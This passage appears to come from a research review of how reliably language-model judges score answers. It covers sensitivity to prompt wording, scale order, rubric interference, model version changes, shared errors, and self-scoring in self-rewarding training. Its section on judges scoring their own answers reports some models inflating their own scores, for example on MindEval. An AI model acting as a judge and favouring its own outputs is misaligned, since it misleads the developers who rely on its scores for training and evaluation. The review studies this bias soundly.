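The experiment covered 25 judges from six providers and 880 items. The judges checked facts, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages and chose the better of two responses. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold that Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for a practically meaningful effect. Coherence ratings lost the most agreement, about three times as much as the next task. Coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced its scale to two values, so the greater room for disagreement on a five-point scale does not fully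 explain the result. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

Subtracting the noise works only if the judge is fairly consistent to begin with, because an erratic judge's agreement can't fall much further when the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time. One judge became so inconsistent with itself inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, that the effect of wording was harder to see. As a result, it seemed less sensitive to wording there than when the researchers called it directly.

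It's also easy to change the meaning by accident. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its factuality prompts reversed what the answers meant, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt, and the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. Noise probably explains only about one of those changes. A 20-run majority matched the 50-run majority about 97 percent of the time, so two 20-run majorities should differ by chance in roughly 6 percent of cases. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

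Much smaller edits can matter too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues added typos or line breaks to judging prompts, or replaced a few words with synonyms. They used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each answer's underlying quality, then measured how much quality varied among answers with the same score. They counted the judge as stable if this spread differed by less than 10 percent between prompt versions.

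None of the seven judges Choi and colleagues tested was stable on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o's figure was 5 or 6 percent on relevance, consistency and fluency but 29 percent on coherence. GPT-4o-mini was stable on relevance and coherence, but its figures were 92 percent on consistency and 60 percent on fluency. Both models were given the same edits, so the prompt alone can't explain which criteria became unstable. The study had no baseline of repeated runs, though, so some of this variation may be noise.

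### Renumbering and relabelling the scale

Kim and colleagues reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, then tested seven judges on five benchmarks, or 35 combinations. The reversal lowered agreement below the repeat-run baseline in 34 of them, and by more than 2 points in 30. The largest drop in agreement on a five-point scale was about 25 points, for GPT-4o-mini on summaries. On a ten-point scale, agreement fell 33 points for Gemma 4 31B.

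Kim and colleagues tested whether the reversed scale simply confused the judge and made its scores more erratic. They had GPT-4o-mini repeat its scoring on both scales for a subset of the summaries. It matched its own scores 90.2 percent of the time on the normal scale and 86.6 percent on the reversed one, but scores from the two scales matched each other only 65.0 percent of the time. The judge was therefore fairly consistent on either scale but applied a somewhat different standard on each.

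Six of the seven judges lost the most agreement on coherence or relevance and the least on consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the numbers when they have something outside the rubric to check against. Coherence ratings are also highly sensitive to rewording, which fits this idea. But GPT-5.4 lost the most agreement on consistency, and safety was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark, even though the safety rubrics are fairly explicit.

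In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed how the scale was presented but kept its direction. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table gives results for two of their five judges on 2,780 answers that people had also scored. The correlation is with the human scores, and 1 would be a perfect match in ranking.

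| Rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores listed from 1 to 5 | – | 0.57 | – | 0.51 |
| Scores listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.58 | 46.2% | 0.52 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.59 | 34.9% | 0.48 |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 0.56 | 30.5% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.58 | 33.0% | 0.48 |

The share of changed scores overstates the effect, because Li and colleagues didn't rerun the original prompt to see how many scores would change anyway. In the test by Kim and colleagues, repeating the prompt changed 22 percent of one judge's scores for summaries. Most of the changes were also small. When the scale given to Qwen3-8B ran from 5 down to 1, the scores that changed moved by an average of about 1.1 points.

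Li and colleagues also added a reference answer with a score attached. Adding one with a score of 5 changed between 35 and 49 percent of scores, usually more than any change to the order or labels. But a reference answer shows the judge what a good answer contains, so this experiment changed the content as well as the presentation. More worryingly, when the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give the answers they were judging a similar score.

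### The order of scores and criteria

Choosing a score from a list of descriptions resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may prefer options in certain positions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this with six open models, using ten orderings of a five-point scale so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would pick the score in each position 20 percent of the time.

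On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, favored the first option, picking it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All three received the same prompts, so the direction of the preference must come from the model.

The order of the criteria also matters. In another experiment, six judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with all the criteria for each text in one prompt. In 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset. For instance, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52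 points above their usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

### Scoring several criteria together

Even if the order stays the same, a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared the verdicts judges gave when scoring each criterion in a separate prompt with those they gave when scoring all the criteria at once. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to 32 criteria each, Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict both ways for 88.7 percent of criteria. But all its verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations, even though the researchers used at most ten criteria for each. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same judge gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time.

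The effect grew with the number of criteria. On questions about scientific research, scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Criteria from unrelated conversations, which a judge should ignore, also changed its verdicts.

In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer about business ethics that cited no source. Judging each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality, and described the idea as accurate but unsupported by a citation. Judging the criteria together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality, and wrote that the answer offered no factual evidence. The two changes cancel out in a simple total, but if factuality counted double, the total would drop from 9 to 8.

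Asgari and colleagues found almost no interference in their security reports, but they used stronger judges and more concrete checks, and either could explain the difference.

### Shifts in level and changes in rank

Preference training uses scores only to compare answers, so many of these shifts could be harmless. Suppose a judge gives two answers the following scores, and the overall score is a weighted average.

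| | Accuracy | Clarity | Equal weights | 40% accuracy, 60% clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| Answer B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.90 | 3.96 |

With equal weights, A wins by 4.0 to 3.9. If a new layout adds 0.3 to every score, the averages become 4.3 and 4.2, and the preference pair stays the same. Even a large shift in one criterion leaves the pair unchanged if it applies equally to both answers. For example, adding 0.8 to both clarity scores raises the original averages to 4.4 and 4.3.

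The ranking of A and B can reverse if the layout gives one criterion more weight. A judge that returns only an overall score might give clarity 60 percent of the weight because it comes first in the list, and then B wins by 3.96 to 3.88. B also wins if the new order raises the scores of clear answers more than those of unclear ones. Raising B's clarity score by 0.3 and leaving A's unchanged gives B an average of 4.05.

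Shifting both answers' scores by the same amount can also change which one wins, depending on the aggregation rule. If an answer needs at least 4 for clarity, only B qualifies at first. When both clarity scores rise by 0.8, A also qualifies and wins because its average is higher. Rounding can also hide a difference between two answers. A judge that leans towards 3.3 for one answer and 3.6 for another would write 3 and 4, but after a shift of 0.3 it would write 4 for both.

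So a gap of 0.80 points in a criterion's average score doesn't by itself show that training would change. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* gives more direct evidence by comparing two rankings of four answers to each request. One ranking was based on ten readings with the score descriptions in different orders, and the other on ten readings in the usual order. The top answer differed for 15 to 41 percent of requests, depending on the judge and the dataset. It differed for 21 to 38 percent with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, so a judge with little average bias can still rank individual answers differently when the order changes.

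Some of these changes may be less serious than they look. The judges gave nearly identical scores when they scored the same prompt repeatedly, so the average of ten scores was usually close to a whole number, and ties between the four answers must have been common. Averaging over different orders would break many of those ties, which still affects training but doesn't overturn a clear preference.

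The correlations that Li and colleagues report don't show how often answers changed rank. Reversing the list altered nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores but barely changed their correlation with human scores. Most answers may have kept their rank, but two sets of scores can also correlate equally well with human scores and still rank the answers differently.

### What accidental effects say about control

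A judge with a settled standard wouldn't rate a story as more engaging because that criterion had moved to the top of the list. But such effects are hard to predict, so they give designers little control. Given the same list, one judge favoured the first option and another the last. Roman numerals mostly improved GPT-4o's agreement with the reference scores but mostly worsened that of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. A designer who found the best layout for one judge would have to test it again after changing the model. In self-rewarding training the model changes every round, so a layout that works at first might not work in later rounds.

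The effects of order differ from model to model, which suggests that they don't come mainly from a sensible reading of the rubric. People often put the most important item first, so a judge could reasonably give the first criterion extra weight, but then judges should mostly shift in the same direction. This explanation also can't account for why the order of the score descriptions matters, since they mean the same thing in any order.

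Reversing the scale lowered GPT-5.4's agreement on summaries by only about 4 points, whereas replacing the hand-written security checks with model-written ones changed the verdict on nearly every correct report. The tasks and judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that incidental details of presentation limit a designer's control without removing it. They probably limit it more for broad criteria such as coherence, where the judge has to supply more of the standard itself.

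### How much averaging and fixed rubrics help

Designers can reduce some of these effects by scoring each answer with several versions of the prompt and averaging the results. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, averaging over ten orders of the score descriptions improved correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083 in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and made no clear difference in the other four. Three orders gave 70 percent of the total gain and five gave 87 percent, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8 percent. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

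In the original self-rewarding loop, Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores from the same prompt, which reduces sampling noise but leaves any bias from the prompt's layout in place. Shuffling the five criteria wouldn't be a simple fix, because the prompt presents each one as an addition to those before it.

Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales also seemed to help. Kim and colleagues found that it improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, by up to 0.040 in rank correlation. However, any second score might have helped, so they compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and of two reversed ones. Mixing did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones, apparently because Gemma judged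 more accurately with the reversed scale on that test.

The two studies' results conflict on whether repeating the same prompt helps, probably because their judges differed in consistency. Repeating the prompt adds nothing if the judge gives the same score every time. Most of the judges Kim and colleagues tested varied more between runs, so repeating the prompt could cancel some of the noise.

Another approach is to interpret the rubric only once. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each rubric into a detailed checklist with rules for citing evidence, then used that checklist unchanged for every answer. Finally, they used 200 human-scored examples to adjust the model's scores to the human scale. When they reversed the order of the criteria or paraphrased the rubric, agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady, while it tended to shift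 more for methods that relied on the raw rubric. Some of this stability may come from the final adjustment, which can correct an overall rise or fall in scores.

To isolate the effect of the fixed checklist, Hong and colleagues removed it and let the judge interpret the raw rubric each time. Agreement with human scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets, but each drop is small compared with its margin of error. Because a model wrote the checklist, fixing it also fixes that model's interpretation of the rubric, including any mistakes.

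More detailed instructions may better hold a model to the designer's own standard. Choi and colleagues tested this on judgments of how natural a dialogue sounded. GPT-4o's sensitivity to small edits fell from 28 to 10 percent with detailed instructions, and to 1 percent when the prompt also required step-by-step reasoning. Results elsewhere were less consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step raised sensitivity on the same criterion from 21 to 47 percent.

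The simplest remedy for interference is to score each criterion in a separate prompt, but a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls to the judge. The researchers who measured interference instead trained judges to reach the same verdicts on a whole list as on each criterion alone. On the science questions, the share of answers for which all of Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts matched rose from 22 to 59 percent. On HealthBench, training also made Qwen3-8B more consistent, but when it scored the criteria together, its agreement with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, fell from 77.3 to 73.1 percent. Before training, Qwen3-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when scoring the criteria together than separately, so its separate verdicts may have been a poor training target.

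## Measurements that compare the text with the model reading it

A few studies vary both the judge and the prompt, which lets researchers compare the two effects in one analysis. Mehrabi and colleagues ran the largest, with 1.07 million scores from four open judges: Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The judges scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions across 27 languages.

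The judges scored answers under nine prompting strategies. The simplest gives the judge the rubric and the answer. Others add scored examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning or a role for the judge, or change the language of the instructions. The table shows the percentage of the variance in scores that was associated with each factor.

| | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics |
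|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7 | 0.6 | 43.8 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| Strategy | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Interaction of judge and strategy | 5.6 | 1.7 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

On every task, the interaction between strategy and judge was larger than the effect of strategy alone, so a strategy that raised one judge's scores often barely changed another's or lowered them. About 85 percent of the variance came from other sources, such as differences between answers, tasks and languages.

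The 1.2 percent is consistent with the large effect Asgari and colleagues found when they changed a rubric's content, because all the strategies for a task used the same rubric.

The choice of answers also affected the shares of variance. Most were reference answers written by people, and average scores for translations and answers to questions were above 4.5 out of 5. When answers are all about equally good, modest differences between judges make up much of the variance. One translation dataset contained machine translations of varying quality. Without it, the judge's share for translation rises from 0.6 to 4.8 percent and the interaction's share from 1.7 to 11.4 percent, although the judges and strategies are the same.

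One judge, Gemma, also had a large influence. Its scores for answers to questions averaged only 2.29 with the simplest strategy, but were in the same range as the other judges' scores with the other strategies. This one unusual combination of judge and strategy increases both the judge's share and the interaction. The two Qwen judges responded similarly to the strategies, with a correlation of 0.82 between their average scores. Gemma's correlations with the other judges were between −0.17 and 0.03. A study with four Qwen judges would probably have found a much smaller interaction.

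### Prompts with more detailed instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, came closer to varying the content. They had ten judges decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the known correct answers. The shortest prompt contained only a basic instruction, and the longest added principles for deciding, a reasoning procedure and several examples.

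Accuracy averaged 96.5 percent and barely depended on the prompt, but the prompt did affect which kind of error the judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3 percent of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest. At 96.5 percent accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the number of wrong answers it accepted fell only from about 17 to 11.

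Switching models changed 4.1 percent of verdicts on average, changing the prompt 2.5 percent, and changing the amount of reasoning 2.0 percent. The effect of reasoning was not statistically significant, so the 2.0 percent may mostly reflect random variation. If so, the prompt had little effect beyond chance on most answers, since 2.5 percent is only slightly higher. On the 47 most disputed answers, switching models changed 36.5 percent of verdicts, changing the prompt 17.5 percent, and changing the amount of reasoning 13.5 percent.

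Changing the numerical scale affected the judges' toxicity ratings more than changing the model did, an exception to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conclusion that the model is the main source of variation. Changing the scale moved the average ratings by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.15 for changing either the model or the prompt. Most of the scale's effect came from a version that ran from −3 to 3. The judges rated sentences as more toxic on it, probably because they took 0 to mean neutral rather than halfway up the scale.

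### Replacing the judge and keeping the text

In self-rewarding training, the judge changes slightly after every round while its prompt stays the same. Studies that replace a judge with its next version resemble part of this process, although in those studies the new version comes from a company's full retraining.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had successive versions of three open models score research proposals with an unchanged rubric. It uses a simple model of what can change:

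s = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each of them, b for its general leniency, and g for how it turns the result into a score. A change in b raises or lowers every score but keeps the answers in the same order, so it would usually do no harm in preference training. A change in w can reorder the answers, which would produce different winners in training. If g becomes flatter, answers that used to get different scores may tie, which would leave fewer usable training pairs.

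Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Between the two versions, 37 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent also changed, though some would change even if the same judge scored the proposals twice. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, and 59 percent of its top group changed. Picking a new top group at random would change 70 percent on average, so the new scores retained little of the old ranking.

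The new Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when converting its assessment into a number. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to the older version. The collapse therefore depended on a particular combination of prompt wording and model weights.

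Giving the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts narrowed the gap between old and new by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. This suggests that little of the gap comes from the newer versions knowing more about the subjects of the proposals.

A larger or newer model may match human ratings no more closely than a smaller or older one when both judge the same text. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved agreement with human ratings, and only on two of the four datasets. On PandaLM, one of the other two, the smallest Qwen3 model agreed with people on 77.9 percent of comparisons and the largest on 76.9 percent.

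In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, and then score all the answers. The choice of judge appeared to have a very large effect, accounting for more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's average score when one judge scored one answer to each question.

That percentage depends on how many questions the scores are averaged over. For the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge contributed 0.95 to the variance of a single score, and differences between questions, repeated answers and everything else contributed 3.28, so the judge's share was 22 percent. Averaging over 80 questions divides the 3.28 by 80, which leaves 0.04, but the same judge scores every question, so its 0.95 stays the same and its share rises to 96 percent.

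Training depends on whether two judges rank a model's answers differently, which neither percentage shows. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues groups these differences with random noise in the part that the factors don't explain.

### Whether the verdict follows from the criteria

Researchers can also examine how a single judge combines the criteria it is given. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They measured how well each judge's scores on the five criteria predicted its verdict, and called this schematic adherence.

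The calculation is a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict:

ô = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Each f is the score on one criterion and each β is its weight. The actual verdict is o, the predicted verdict is ô and the average verdict is ō. An R² of 1 means the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and an R² of 0 means they predict no better than the average verdict does. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge did more than add up the weighted scores, and kept the higher R².

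| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Feuer and colleagues take the low values as evidence that judges depart from their own rubric. The values could be low because a judge applies a hidden standard in its overall verdict, but they could also be low because its verdicts are noisy or because the regression poorly describes a judge that follows its instructions.

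The regression can fit poorly even when the judge follows the prompt. The prompt tells the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the task at hand, but the regression uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge follows the prompt perfectly, scoring factual questions entirely on correctness and creative ones entirely on style. If there are equal numbers of each, and the correctness and style scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the best single set of weights gives each criterion 0.5, and R² is only 0.5.

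Changes in the weights matter much less when the criteria are strongly correlated. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same judge would get an R² of about 0.97. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If the criteria are that strongly correlated in individual verdicts, changes in the weights can't explain most of the low R² values. However, the correlations may be lower for individual verdicts if the published ones were computed from averages for whole models.

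Unreadable verdicts, which the software recorded as ties, could also explain some of DeepSeek's unexplained variance, but not most of it. They made up 13 to 17 percent of its criterion scores in the no-reasoning settings that gave the lowest R². If a perfectly consistent judge had 15 percent of its criterion scores replaced by ties at random, its R² would still be about 0.85.

Running the judge again on the same pairs would help to separate a hidden standard from noise. If its verdict departs from the criterion scores in the same direction both times, it is probably applying a consideration that the five scores don't capture, whereas unrelated departures are mostly noise. Reasoning raised R² for both QwQ and DeepSeek, which suggests that weak execution was part of the problem, since there is no obvious reason why reasoning would reduce the effect of a settled hidden standard.

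*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures bias as √(1 − R²) and attributes it mainly to the design of the benchmark. But with the same rubric, this measure is about 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek without reasoning. The design may well contribute, but a difference this large must be largely due to the judges.

A high R² is ambiguous too. A judge could form a general impression first and then choose criterion scores to fit it, which would also make its overall verdict easy to predict from those scores. R² measures whether a judge's scores are consistent with each other, and no one changed the rubric to test whether the scores would change too.

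### Criteria that run together

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that judges form such general impressions. In the study, GPT-3.5 scored summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched human ratings for a different criterion better than those for the same one. Its scores for the four criteria were also more closely correlated with one another than the human ratings were, and its explanations included considerations that belonged to other criteria.

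The higher correlations are weak evidence on their own. Random error lowers measured correlations, so two criteria with a true correlation of 0.8 will show a correlation of only 0.56 if 30 percent of the variance in each set of ratings is noise. GPT-3.5's scores combined several samples, which reduces noise and could make the criteria look more closely related in its scores than in people's ratings.

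Hu and colleagues therefore designed a more direct test with 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of a text. For example, moving the last sentence of a summary to the beginning makes it less coherent but doesn't affect its grammar, so its grammar score should not fall. They also varied how fully the prompt defined each criterion, to check whether vague definitions caused models to confuse one criterion with another. They found that even GPT-4 confused criteria.

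*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern in about 12,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. In a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could make several scores move together, correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single factor, while conciseness was mostly separate. Feuer and colleagues found their high correlations even though their prompt told judges not to mix criteria.

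Some of this overlap is probably real. One set of models that Feuer and colleagues compared ranged from GPT-4 to a 125-million-parameter model. Very weak models write answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly phrased at once, so even accurate scores for correctness and style would be correlated in that set. One model's answers to the same request are more alike. A judge scoring its own answers might therefore separate the criteria better, or its general impression might affect the scores more because the real differences are small.

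A judge can also rely on what it already knows instead of what the text says. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had thirteen judges grade answers against a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced that reference with a different one. A judge that followed the text would grade by the new reference, even if it was false. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.3 70B followed the original references 96.0 percent of the time but followed random replacements only 36.2 percent of the time. With plausible replacements, its accuracy fell much less, from 92.0 to 78.8 percent.

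The judge could compare an answer with a reference, so lack of ability can't explain most of the drop. It seems to have graded by its own knowledge when the reference was obviously wrong. Developers would often want this, since a strange reference is usually a mistake. This behavior also fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that judges resist definitions of safety that conflict with their training.

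### Errors that different judges share

When several judges disagree with human labels in the same way, they may have similar standards, or the text may have led them all to the same reading. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with five judges. Three were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before they answer. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer.

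All five judges read identical criteria for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, drawn from nine sets with human labels. On all seven sets that mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For example, on assistant replies, agreement between Jev and the language models was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the labels was 0.31. On essays by English learners, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18.

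Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each of the seven sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 percent. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected figure would be 50.3 percent. That baseline allows for general harshness because it is based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label.

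There are several explanations for this pattern:

- **Literal reading of the text.** The human raters had the original instructions for each dataset, but the judges read versions that the researchers had written. Raters may also have followed conventions that neither text contains, such as overlooking small slips in an otherwise good essay. The judges could then have applied their text correctly and still disagreed with the labels. TypeSafe warns that Jev may read negation and the scope of a question too literally. The language models had instructions to take care with both and still repeated its errors, so that particular kind of literalness is probably not the main cause.
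- **Shared training.** The judges may have learned similar ideas of quality from similar data. The companies haven't disclosed enough about their training data to check this. The Decider's developers did use an OpenAI model from the same family as one of the judges to label some of its training examples.
- **Reluctance to give top marks.** People put 36.3 percent of the essay ratings at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the language models put at most 4.2 percent there. Part of the gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly between two levels, and rounding them up raised the labels by about 0.23 levels on average. A general reluctance would explain low scores but not why the judges repeated so many of Jev's specific errors.
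- **Disagreement among raters.** In the sets with several raters per answer, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. Some of these may be errors only in the sense that a narrow majority chose another level.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their data can't separate these causes. The Decider's results complicate all of them. With one way of asking the question, it matched the human labels on 51.0 percent of the essay ratings, about as often as a human rater matched the others (51.4 percent). It read the same criteria as the other judges, so the text didn't make low marks inevitable. Its training may have taught it how raters usually apply such scales, but the researchers haven't confirmed an explanation.

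A good test would be to give the same criteria to people who were never trained in the raters' conventions. If they disagreed with the labels in the same way the judges did, the text would probably be the cause. If they agreed with the original raters, the judges' shared training would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also give the judges the raters' original instructions and see how many errors disappear.

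Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can correct. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one on a difficult set of comparisons, its accuracy rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent because it kept making the same mistakes. Panels of models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, so a mixed panel offers more variety, though less than the same number of independent judges would.

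Agreement can even come from features unrelated to the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scoring methods that ignored the quality being judged still reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. Judges that all favoured long or neatly formatted answers could therefore agree with each other, and often with the labels, without following the rubric. Shared errors may also have inflated the accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured. For 553 of their 600 answers, they treated the verdict given by at least 90 percent of their judge designs as correct, so an error shared by nearly all the judges would count as correct.

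### Judges that score their own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers, so that its scores don't reflect the text alone. Zhu and colleagues had five models score their own answers and each other's on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges give general scores from 1 to 10. MindEval consists of simulated mental health conversations, which the judges score from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.

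Zhu and colleagues point to Qwen 2.5 7B as a likely case of self-preference on MT-Bench, where its own scores tied it for first place although the five judges together ranked it last. But Qwen's averages for the five models were all between 7.87 and 8.02, each with a margin of error of at least 0.15, so the tie is weak evidence of self-preference. On MindEval, where its scores varied more, Qwen ranked itself last.

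Comparisons between the stronger models are more revealing. The table shows how much higher each judge scored the first model than the second, calculated from the published averages. A negative number means the first model scored lower.

| Judge | GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Flash, MT-Bench | GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Flash, MindEval | Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GPT-5.2, MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GPT-5.2, MindEval |
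|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Llama | −0.17 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| GPT | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.76 | 0.29 |
| Gemini | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| Claude | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.45 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored itself well above Gemini, while all four other judges scored it slightly below. On MindEval, GPT-5.2 gave itself no larger a lead over Gemini than Qwen gave it, and it ranked Claude above itself. This fits Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that specific rubrics give a judge less opportunity to favor its own style.

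Claude showed no clear preference for itself on MT-Bench, but on MindEval it put itself 1.45 points ahead of GPT-5.2, nearly twice the lead any other judge gave Claude. Gemini's scores covered almost the same range, so Claude's larger lead isn't simply a result of using more of the scale. Three of the other four judges also ranked Claude first, so its conversations may well have been the best, but that wouldn't explain the size of the lead it gave itself. A likely reason is that a model's training shapes both how it comforts a distressed person and how it interprets "empathy" in a rubric. Its answers would then fit its own reading of the criteria unusually well, even if it never recognised the answers as its own.

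The two benchmarks differ in task, scale and length as well as rubric, so comparing them can't isolate the rubric's effect. A cleaner experiment would have each model score the same answers with and without the rubric, and test whether the rubric shrinks the extra margin the model gives its own answers.

Detailed instructions didn't remove another possible sign of favouritism. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, an older Gemini model wrote all the exam answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged them. Under every prompt, at least 96.6 percent of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted, even though the prompt included the correct answer. The study had no answers from other companies' models, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may accept their wrong answers just as readily.

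For self-scoring, it matters more whether a judge overlooks the mistakes it tends to make. If a model has learned a false claim, it may include the claim in one answer, leave it out of another, and then give the first answer credit for accuracy. A rubric that requires accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because the judge would mark the false claim as accurate. To measure the effect, researchers could have the model and an equally accurate outside judge apply the same rubric to the model's answers, whose errors are already known, and count how often each scores the wrong answer higher.

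## Constitutional principles as scoring standards

A constitutional principle has to apply to any conversation, so it can't list the facts a good answer contains, as a rubric for one task can. It usually names a value, such as harmlessness or respect for privacy, and leaves the judge to work out what that value requires in each case. *Constitutional AI*, the paper that introduced the method, describes several steps for turning such principles into scores, some of which affect the scores even when the wording of the principles stays the same.

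### From a principle to a score

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would name an app when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first stage did not yet involve scoring. In each of four rounds per request, the software drew one of sixteen principles at random, and the model criticised its answer under that principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

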